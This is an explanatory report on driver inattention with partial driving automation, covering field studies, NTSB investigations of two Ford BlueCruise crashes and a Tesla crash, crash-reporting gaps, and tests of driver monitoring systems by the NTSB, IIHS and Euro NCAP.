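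The researchers suggest that drivers may misunderstand what the system can do, and that its good performance reinforces the misunderstanding. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) objected to headlines that took the study as proof that every Tesla owner becomes inattentive. The comparison also has a weakness, because drivers often switch off automation when they are about to change lanes or leave the motorway, which requires quick looks at the mirrors and windows. They would probably have glanced at the screen less then even if Autopilot had no effect on attention.

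*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, another, more reassuring analysis of the MIT recordings, reports that owners drove 34.8 percent of their miles on Autopilot and maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they anticipated or responded to difficult situations in time. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them.

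Both results can be true, since a driver can look at a screen for three seconds and still look up in time almost every time. But the second study started from moments when Autopilot disengaged, so it would have missed cases where a driver should have taken over but didn't, and nothing happened. Very rare lapses could also be missing by chance. If drivers failed to respond to one tricky situation in 10,000, the chance of finding no failures among 8,729 would be 42 percent.

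### The first month with a new system

Recordings of people new to automation can show how their habits form. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes the first IIHS–MIT trial, in which 20 volunteers borrowed either a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports little or no difference at first between manual and automated driving. Ian Reagan told The Truth About Cars that after a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

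The 2024 study reanalysed the Volvo drivers from that trial and added two more groups. The combined 8,620 miles of driving were all on motorways and similar roads. The table shows the share of driving time people spent on distractions involving their hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
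|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software updates (10 people) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the steering update (10 people) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After a further update to the warnings (9 people) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in the first two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but two weeks later their distraction with it was more than three times as high. One would expect this if people began cautiously and then came to trust the car. The third group was distracted almost a third of the time from the beginning.

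The third group had newer software and did more motorway driving. Its training also emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas the first two groups' training had emphasised the limits. In Beggiato and Krems's simulator experiment, drivers who knew the limits of their cruise control were more careful from the first drive, so the training may well have mattered. The Volvo study can't confirm this because too many other things changed at the same time.

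The percentages come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the second group used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total, nine of them while distracted. The first group used it for about an hour, with both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes. Reagan and colleagues calculated that the odds of having both hands off were 17 times as high as in manual driving, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 88. In the same weeks, the second group always kept at least one hand on the wheel. The evidence that drivers were more distracted is therefore better than the evidence for how much more, and the figures for hands-free driving may not apply to other drivers.

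Mueller and colleagues cite 2021 studies by Dunn and colleagues and by Noble and colleagues, which also found that once drivers are familiar with partial automation, they often use it to help them do other things.

### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Tesla drivers also learned how to manage the car's reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly, then added more insistent alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

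The participants drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen led to a lockout, 12 of them involving the same driver.

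Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while the number of escalations fell by 64 percent. Camera recordings showed that drivers had become less attentive, although the fall in escalations alone would suggest the opposite. In the seconds around each reminder, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also let go again sooner after a reminder stopped.

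This is good evidence that the drivers had learned what the car would let them do. It doesn't show that they misjudged how well it could drive, because someone can learn to silence a reminder without believing the car is infallible.

### Does Level 2 prevent crashes?

More distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, because the automation might prevent more crashes than the distraction causes. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli say the data on Level 2's safety benefits are mixed, citing several analyses from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance losses. The evidence for crash avoidance systems, such as emergency braking, is much clearer. Reagan and colleagues cite a series of studies in which cars with such systems had significantly fewer crashes than cars without them.

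Insurance claims are unlikely to settle the question for Level 2. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles elsewhere. Americans drive about a third of their miles on motorways and similar roads, so the overall rate is three crashes per million miles. If owners use Level 2 for half of their motorway miles, halving the crash rate on those miles reduces their total crashes by only 3 percent, and doubling it raises the total by 6 percent. Small differences between the people who buy the system and those who don't could hide either effect. Cars with Level 2 usually have emergency braking too, which lowers claims whether or not anyone uses the automated steering.

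Comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off avoids this dilution, but the miles driven with it on differ from those driven with it off. In the next table, Level 2 has no effect on safety.

| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 on | 90% | 1.3 |
| All driving | 33% | 3.0 |

People use Level 2 automation on safer roads, which alone makes driving with it on look 2.3 times as safe as driving with it off. If its users also crash a third less often on every kind of road, because they are experienced drivers in new cars with emergency braking, the apparent advantage grows to about 3.5 times.

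Tesla claims that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is up to nine times safer than human driving. Bryan Reimer of MIT told NPR that nobody outside the company can verify this because Tesla releases so little data. The system also works on local roads, so road type probably distorts its figures less than it would for a motorway-only system. But drivers choose when to switch it on, and may take over for the hardest parts of a trip. A fair comparison would match roads, drivers and the age of the cars, and would count a crash against the automation if the driver took the wheel a second before impact.

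Crash counts alone don't support either side. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla's driver assistance was involved in a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Subscriptions to Full Self-Driving had grown by 67 percent in a year, so the number of crashes could have risen even if each mile had become safer.

### Overtrust, boredom or choice

Owners' survey answers and the recordings both indicate that drivers do more things besides driving when the automation is on, but they are less consistent about the effect of reminders. Among Autopilot users in the 2021 survey who had been doing something else when a reminder came, 36 percent said reminders made them do such things less often and 19 percent said more often. The 14 recorded drivers became more disengaged around reminders over the month.

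These were different people, and most of the surveyed owners had owned their cars for more than two years. Still, drivers may not recognise their own workarounds. Only 6 percent of those Autopilot users said they had done something to stop the reminders so they could carry on. Most drivers are unlikely to consider nudging the wheel a workaround, because they are following the car's instructions.

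Both methods probably miss the worst behaviour. An owner who sleeps at the wheel may not admit it to an interviewer and is unlikely to volunteer for a study with cameras. Reagan and colleagues also had to exclude video that was too dark to analyse, so their study provides little evidence about driving at night, when people are more likely to be drowsy.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, an MIT study of 16 Tesla owners, found that drivers looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more often immediately after switching Autopilot on, and that the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. Some of those glances may have been checks that the system was on. Boredom can't explain why drivers let go of the wheel at once, because it should build up gradually during an uneventful drive. They may have trusted the car already, or switched Autopilot on to free their hands.

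The 2021 survey helps distinguish overtrust from knowingly taking a risk, because it asked owners both what they did and what they thought was safe. Among Super Cruise users, 60 percent thought texting while driving was safe and 49 percent did it at least sometimes, which fits overtrust. Among Autopilot users, 32 percent thought it was safe but 44 percent did it, so at least 12 percent texted without believing it was safe. A better explanation of the car's limits is unlikely to stop those drivers.

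## Crash investigations and incident reports

Recordings of ordinary driving seldom include a crash, but investigators start with one and reconstruct what happened from the wreckage, the car's stored data and witnesses' accounts. In the United States, two federal agencies investigate crashes involving partly automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of selected crashes, but can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, looks for safety defects and can order a recall.

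### San Antonio: a stopped car in plain view

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading for Houston on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. Its driver was following the navigation system's directions to a charging station. The car was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), slightly above the 70 mph limit, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver had roughly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes intoxication.

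The road was straight, lit and almost empty, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. An approaching driver had a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (400 m) away, a distance the Ford would cover in about 12 seconds at its speed. Shortly before the crash, the driver of a Chevrolet came up behind the Honda at an estimated 65 to 70 mph and changed lanes in time.

Still, drivers on an empty road at night don't expect a stopped car, and a quick glance is too short to notice that one is growing larger in view. The Ford driver gave the road only quick glances. The car alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. The next table shows where the driver looked after that, with distances calculated from the Ford's speed.

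| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

At this speed, a car braking at 8.5 m/s² needs about 66 m to stop. When the driver looked up 120 m from the Honda, the driver had 1.6 seconds left to start braking. At the next look, 53 m away, the driver could no longer have stopped in time but might still have been able to swerve. The NTSB cites a 2007 simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard.

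The driver's best chance to avoid the crash came at the alert 8 seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 270 m away and there was plenty of room to stop. The alert did not escalate, which means the driver probably looked up, but not for long enough to realise that the Honda was stationary. No further alert followed, because even a very short look at the road restarted the camera's 5-second timer. The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

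### Philadelphia: facing the road with a phone in hand

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

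The Ford's camera recorded that the driver was looking towards the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before impact. An image from 2 seconds before impact shows the driver holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The recording was misleading because the camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road behind it. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but the NTSB could not examine the phone, so nobody knows what was on its screen.

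The driver had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre (g/dL) of blood serum. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, then added the alcohol the body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL per hour. The resulting estimate for the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A later test also found cannabis, but the sampling time was not documented, so the result is weak evidence of the driver's state at the wheel.

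The high speed left less time to react. The road curved, and the Elantra came into view about 524 feet (160 m) ahead. At 72 mph, the Ford would cover that distance in about 5 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph speed limit. A driver who reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 8.5 m/s² needs about 127 m to stop from 72 mph, but only 64 m from 45 mph. If nothing had blocked the view, a sober driver who was watching the road could therefore have stopped even from 72 mph, with about a second to spare.

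A Hyundai Genesis may have blocked the Ford driver's view of the stopped cars before its own driver swerved round them and lost control. The NTSB cannot say when the Genesis left the lane, because the Ford's main automation recorder stored only the last 2 seconds. If the Genesis moved out late, the Ford driver faced a situation similar to the Swedish test-track experiment, in which the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal an obstacle 3 seconds away.

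There is no evidence that the Genesis was driving itself, so its driver's loss of control shows how difficult the manoeuvre is, not how automation affects a driver's steering.

### Why neither Ford braked

Neither Ford braked or steered to avoid the collision. The cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary vehicles at these speeds, so the last safeguard was automatic emergency braking, which was switched on in both cars.

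The Philadelphia car's stored data show that its combined camera and radar system was tracking a moving vehicle at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact. This was probably the Genesis as it left the lane. The system then registered nothing ahead for more than a second. At 0.4 seconds, with the Elantra 15 m away, it registered a stationary vehicle with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, far too late to help.

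The NTSB concluded that both situations were likely beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. The Mach-E had done well in official and insurers' tests, but those tests did not cover approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed. American tests with a stopped car went up to 25 mph for emergency braking and 45 mph for warnings, and the European programme went up to about 50 mph. Based on these results, the NTSB thinks the systems would have been more likely to warn the Philadelphia driver sooner or reduce the impact at 45 mph.

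From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including in the dark. Between 62 and 90 mph, they will only have to start braking. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact even if it began braking hard only 146 feet (45 m) from a stopped vehicle. According to a study of American crash data, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph. Automatic braking of this kind comes close to what Bainbridge wanted for fast failures, an automatic response that does not depend on the operator.

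### Probable causes and Ford's response

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation system. It attributed this to the driver's overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane also contributed.

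In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. It again attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. The driver's speed and Ford's design also contributed. BlueCruise worked even when the function that adjusts the cruising speed to the limit was off. With the function on, a driver could still set the car to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone.

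The NTSB recommended that Ford allow BlueCruise to run in new vehicles only when emergency braking is on, curb the speeding it allows, and improve its monitoring of drivers. Ford said that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to Shepardson of Reuters. That was true of the driver in Philadelphia, but police in San Antonio found no sign that the Ford driver there was intoxicated. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

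Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks people are buying hands-free systems to drive home drunk. The Philadelphia crash shows how dangerous that would be, but one case can't show how common it is, or even that this driver had planned it.

### Did the drivers trust the cars too much?

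The NTSB interviewed neither Ford driver, so it had to infer overreliance from what they did. The inference is easy because the NTSB defines overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. Any driver who stops watching the road while the system is on is overreliant by that definition, so overreliance can't also explain why the driver stopped watching.

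The data show that the San Antonio driver relied on the automated steering, since few people could repeatedly look away for 5 seconds at 75 mph and stay in their lane without it. This reliance was justified in a narrow sense, because the car steered well until the impact.

The driver's beliefs about the brakes are unknown. They may have expected the car to stop for any obstacle, which would be a wrong mental model and overtrust in one function. Or they may have assumed that the road was empty and not thought about the brakes. Better information about the car could correct the first belief but would do little about the second. The driver had bought the car new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles, and showed knowledge of BlueCruise when speaking to Ford. The NTSB therefore ruled out inexperience as a factor, though an experienced driver can still be unaware of a limit that the owner's manual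 omits.

Advertising could also have shaped what drivers expected. At the NTSB's hearing, Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. There is no evidence that either driver had seen it.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence of overtrust, because alcohol and phone use could explain it. Hands-free mode had been on for only 86 seconds, so a long, boring stretch of supervision can't be why the driver stopped paying attention. According to the data, the driver was also looking away from the road at 77 mph in the seconds before BlueCruise came on. The driver may have spent some of that time looking at the controls to switch it on. But a driver who already looked away while driving manually may have used the automation to make that habit easier, rather than developing the habit from trusting the car.

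### Katy: an accelerator pressed to the floor

A driver's input may have made the car dangerous in a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 failed to turn where a residential street ended at a junction, and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing a woman inside. The speed limit was 30 mph. NTSB's preliminary notice, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent.

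A driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home told police that he had passed out while using the car's driver-assistance system, according to The Next Web (*The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*). Investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". He faces a manslaughter charge.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause of the crash or explained why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web nevertheless states that the NTSB blamed the driver and cleared the software. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, writes more cautiously that the pedal data suggest the software was not at fault.

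The driver may have pressed the accelerator because he found the car too slow, pressed it when he meant to brake, or lost consciousness in a way that pushed his foot down. The searches are consistent with impatience with the software, but they don't show what happened in those few seconds. A precise record of the pedal's movement, medical evidence and any cabin camera images might help the NTSB distinguish between these explanations.

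A pedal sensor measures 100 percent whether the driver flooring the accelerator is unconscious or impatient, so a car that gives the accelerator priority speeds up in both cases. Other information could have cast doubt on the pedal input, such as the approaching end of the street or the driver's eyes, if they were closed. But the software would have had little time to use it, because a car accelerating at a steady 5 m/s² takes 3.6 seconds and 80 m to go from 30 to 70 mph. Delaying the response to every hard press of the accelerator could also deny full power to a driver who needed it to escape a collision.

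### When the driver wrongly believes the system is on

In August 2026, the football coach Kyle Shanahan told reporters about the crash he had after bending down for his phone, believing his Tesla was driving itself. The crash left him with broken bones and a concussion. According to Carscoops, he said he had "zero worries" at 20 mph with the automation on.

That confidence may have been reasonable for a car that was steering itself slowly along a familiar kind of road, but he was wrong to think the car was steering itself. Knowing more about the system's limits would not have helped him, but an unmistakable signal that it was off might have. The available account is Shanahan's own and does not explain why the system was off, so it is unclear whether he forgot to switch it on or cancelled it by accident.

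Official statistics can miss crashes that happen because a driver wrongly thought the system was on. NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds beforehand, but they don't have to report a crash if the system had been off for longer.

### Sleeping drivers and the federal investigations of Tesla

Sleep is difficult to prove after a crash, but NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter to the Transportation Secretary and asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something covers the cabin camera or when a driver wears sunglasses or a hat.

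Some of the people in the videos may have been pretending to sleep, and viewers can seldom confirm which system was on. The videos also can't show how often drivers fall asleep, because most who do are probably never filmed. But if even a few of the videos are genuine, the cars' safeguards sometimes failed to keep drivers awake.

As of September 2026, NHTSA had two open investigations into Full Self-Driving. One, which began in 2024, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns crashes in fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA suspects that the system may not detect when its view has deteriorated, or may not warn the driver. If so, drivers who rely on a warning may not get one, although they can see the fog themselves. In March 2026 the agency upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, the last step before it can order a recall.

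The other probe, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars. According to Condon, it concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves, leading to more than a dozen crashes and nearly two dozen injuries. In such incidents, the driver must be ready to correct what the car does, as well as notice what it fails to do. Over the past decade, NHTSA has also opened 46 special investigations of individual crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving technology. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

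These probes follow earlier ones dating back to a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, which killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot and was the first fatal partial automation crash that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Before a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on a phone while Autopilot was on. In all its earlier Level 2 investigations, the NTSB listed inattention due to overreliance as part of the probable cause. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to strengthen the safeguards that keep Autopilot drivers attentive. The 17 videos from 2026 suggest that drivers can still defeat or outlast such safeguards, but they don't show whether the recall made this less common.

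### Crashes that go unrecorded

Much of what the NTSB learned about the two Fords came from data that Ford had chosen to store about its automation. No federal rule requires carmakers to record whether a Level 2 system was on. Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read the camera data, and without Ford's help neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on. In the San Antonio crash, the main automation module stored no data about the crash, and the NTSB could not determine why.

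European rules require new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. American rules will require 20 seconds of basic data, such as speed and braking, but nothing about automation. NHTSA had planned to consider adding automation data but dropped the plan in 2025.

A carmaker has to find out about a crash before it can report it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Ford's cars did not send the company a message when the airbags deployed. Tesla's cars do send data after crashes, and 83 percent of Tesla's reports to NHTSA came from that data.

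This difference helps explain the lopsided federal figures. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85 percent of the total, while no other established carmaker reported more than 99. Homendy said it was unfair to conclude that Tesla's system is worse, because the company is much better at reporting. The totals must also depend on how many cars each company has on the road and how much people use the automation.

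Crash reports filed with NHTSA can still give the public little information. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched these crashes to Tesla's reports. The reports show that driver assistance was on and the cars were stationary, but Tesla withheld the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information.

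The software may have braked for something that wasn't there. Or the drivers may have stopped responding, and the software may have halted the cars by design, as BlueCruise does when a driver ignores its alerts and the lane markings aren't visible. The two causes would need different remedies, and outsiders can't tell which one applies. If the software was designed to make these stops, it left the cars in the same position as the Honda in San Antonio.

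The most important missing figure is how far people drive with these systems on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report this mileage, and closed the request in 2026, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate, and even a crash rate would leave out the times a driver noticed a stopped car and took over without trouble.

A 2024 IIHS study cited by the NTSB compared Nissan and BMW models with and without Level 2 systems and found no fewer crashes in the cars that had them. Partly for this reason, Homendy calls the systems convenience features. But the cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

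Even a perfect investigation can't show how many crashes automation causes by making drivers less attentive. Suppose 1,000 drivers using automation and 1,000 driving manually each come up behind a stopped car at night. If 100 of the first group and 50 of the second are looking at a screen and crash, investigators will find a distracted driver in each of the 100 automated cars. They could reasonably attribute all 100 crashes to overreliance, although about half would have happened without automation. To estimate how many crashes automation caused, researchers need to know how often drivers look away in each mode when nothing goes wrong.

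## Tests of the systems that monitor the driver

A driver monitoring system checks for signs that usually go with attention, such as force on the steering wheel, gaze towards the road and open eyes, because it can't sense attention directly. When one of these signs is missing, a timer starts, and the system warns the driver if the timer runs out. An inattentive driver gets no warning if the sensors still detect the expected signs or if the timer keeps restarting.

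### What each signal misses

A torque sensor detects the small forces of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in its hands-required mode displays a message after 15 seconds without any such force. Some other cars have touch sensors in the rim. A torque sensor can miss a driver who holds the wheel still, and either kind of sensor can respond to the resting hands of a sleeping driver.

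Many cars also have a camera facing the driver. It typically uses infrared light, which the driver can't see, so it can work at night. Software finds the head and eyes, estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone. Ford's zones include the windscreen, instrument panel, central screen, side windows and footwells, and only gaze towards the windscreen counts as attentive. The estimated direction can be wrong by up to 4.1°, which is about 7 cm at the lower edge of the windscreen but 7 m, or two lanes, on the road 100 m ahead. A camera with this margin of error can show that a driver is facing the road, but not whether they are looking at a stopped car or the empty lane beside it.

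The camera can also measure how long the eyes stay closed. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the main safety rating scheme for new cars in Europe, defines a closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep. At 120 km/h, a car covers 100 m in 3 seconds. Drooping eyelids might give an earlier sign, but the protocol covers drivers whose eyes open by anything from 6 to 12 mm, so one person's half-closed eye can be open as far as another's fully open one.

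None of these signals shows what a driver is thinking about or expects the car to do. Nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle in the Swedish test-track experiment were looking at the road, so a gaze camera would not have warned them at that point.

### Ford's timer, step by step

The NTSB describes how the Mach-E responds when a driver using BlueCruise looks away from the road:

1. *Timer starts.* The camera registers that the driver's gaze has left the windscreen.
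2. *First alert at 5 seconds.* If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there. If they are looking anywhere else, a chime accompanies the message.
3. *Chime at 8 seconds.* A driver who got only the message now gets the chime as well.
4. *Escalation.* If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more insistent until the car brakes.
5. *Reset.* If the camera registers a look at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer normally goes back to zero.

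The weak point is the reset, which kept the San Antonio driver from getting another alert in the 8 seconds before the crash. A stricter limit on single glances would not have helped much in the last 5 seconds, because each look at the central screen lasted less than 2 seconds, the maximum that American design guidelines recommend.

Suppose a driver types an address into the navigation system, repeatedly looking at the screen for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second. In one minute at 120 km/h, the car travels 2 km and the driver looks away from the road for 50 seconds. Ford's timer never gets past 2.5 seconds, so no alert sounds. The next table compares Ford's timer with a rule that adds up the time spent looking away and issues an alert when the total reaches 10 seconds within any 30-second period.

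| Time | Driver has just looked at | Ford's timer | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 3.0 s | Road | 0 s | 2.5 s |
| 5.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 6.0 s | Road | 0 s | 5.0 s |
| 8.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 9.0 s | Road | 0 s | 7.5 s |
| 11.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 10.0 s: alert |

Euro NCAP uses this 10-second rule, although carmakers may propose another method. The NTSB reports that the count resets only after a 2-second look at the road. A driver who alternated between looking at the screen for 2.9 seconds and the road for 2 seconds would avoid an alert while looking away 59 percent of the time. That driver would at least have a reasonable chance of noticing a stopped car during one of the longer looks at the road.

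The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds, so a cumulative rule would probably have triggered an alert unless a longer look at the road had reset the count. But a driver who needs 2 seconds to react must get the alert at least 4 seconds before impact to stop from that speed. The driver got an alert 8 seconds before impact and then went back to the screen, so another alert might not have been enough.

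### A phone in the line of sight

After the Philadelphia crash, NTSB investigators tested whether the camera system could classify a look at a phone as a look at the road. They sat a test driver in another Mach-E and matched the seat, steering column and arm positions to those of the driver in the crash. The test driver looked at markers on and just below the windscreen, and at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators recorded the zone the system assigned to each look.

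| Test driver looked at | No phone | Phone held sideways | Phone held upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower part of the windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen | Instruments | Instruments* | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone there | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |

*On the left side, the result alternated between instruments and windscreen.

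The system located the markers well, but it classified every look at the phone as a look at the road. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so its view doesn't include objects between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The car would have to detect the phone itself, perhaps with a second camera, because the phone and the road can lie in the same direction and more accurate gaze tracking would not distinguish them.

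The investigators took 15 readings with only one test driver, so the test can't show how often the mistake happens with other people or other ways of holding a phone. It does show that the Philadelphia driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert.

### IIHS's safeguard ratings

*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) rates 14 Level 2 systems from nine brands, one as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor. IIHS engineers covered the camera or the driver's face, had the driver look down, and had the driver let go of the wheel. With hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone. The automation should not start under these conditions, or should issue an alert if it is already on. No system passed every test. BMW's did not react to a covered camera or face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver camera.

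IIHS also timed what happened when a driver stopped paying attention. It wants two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. A third kind of alert or emergency slowing should follow before 20 seconds, and the car should be slowing by 35 seconds. These limits are generous, since a car at 120 km/h covers 330 m in 10 seconds and almost 1.2 km in 35. Even so, seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Lexus's Teammate, the only system rated acceptable, gave both after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16.

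Ford's BlueCruise met all the requirements for attention reminders and nearly met those for monitoring, but it failed to detect the foam block. IIHS published this result nine days after the Philadelphia crash. In IIHS's example of a reminder test, the driver looks away and does not look back, so the test would not reveal the problem with Ford's reset. The Mach-E still got a poor rating overall, because the ratings also cover, for example, whether the automation can run with emergency braking switched off.

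The ratings are a poor guide to cars on sale in late 2026. Carmakers have had more than two years to change their software, and the Tesla versions tested predated the company's December 2023 recall. NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* also disagreed about some of the same vehicles, which suggests that the results depend partly on what the tester chooses to measure. Speed assistance is the next behaviour-related technology that IIHS will add to its top safety award, with the first ratings due in 2027.

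### Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

According to Auto Express, Euro NCAP awards 25 points for drowsiness and distraction alerts from 2026, up from two under its previous scheme. The new requirements go well beyond what the Fords in the two crashes could do.

| | 2022 Mach-E using BlueCruise | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 to 4 s |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Alert after 10 s in total within 30 s |
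| Phone | No detection at the top of the wheel | Detection in the lap, on a mount and in several hand-held positions |
| Drowsiness | No detection while the car steers | Detection by the time the driver is at 8 on the nine-point Karolinska scale |

To get full marks, a car has to respond as well as warn. If the driver is distracted, its collision warning or emergency braking must come at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. At 80 km/h, this gives emergency braking an extra 4.4 m. If the car brakes at 8.5 m/s², that is enough to stop it just short of an obstacle it would otherwise have hit at 30 km/h. Earlier braking helps even if the driver ignores every alert, but only if the car detects the obstacle.

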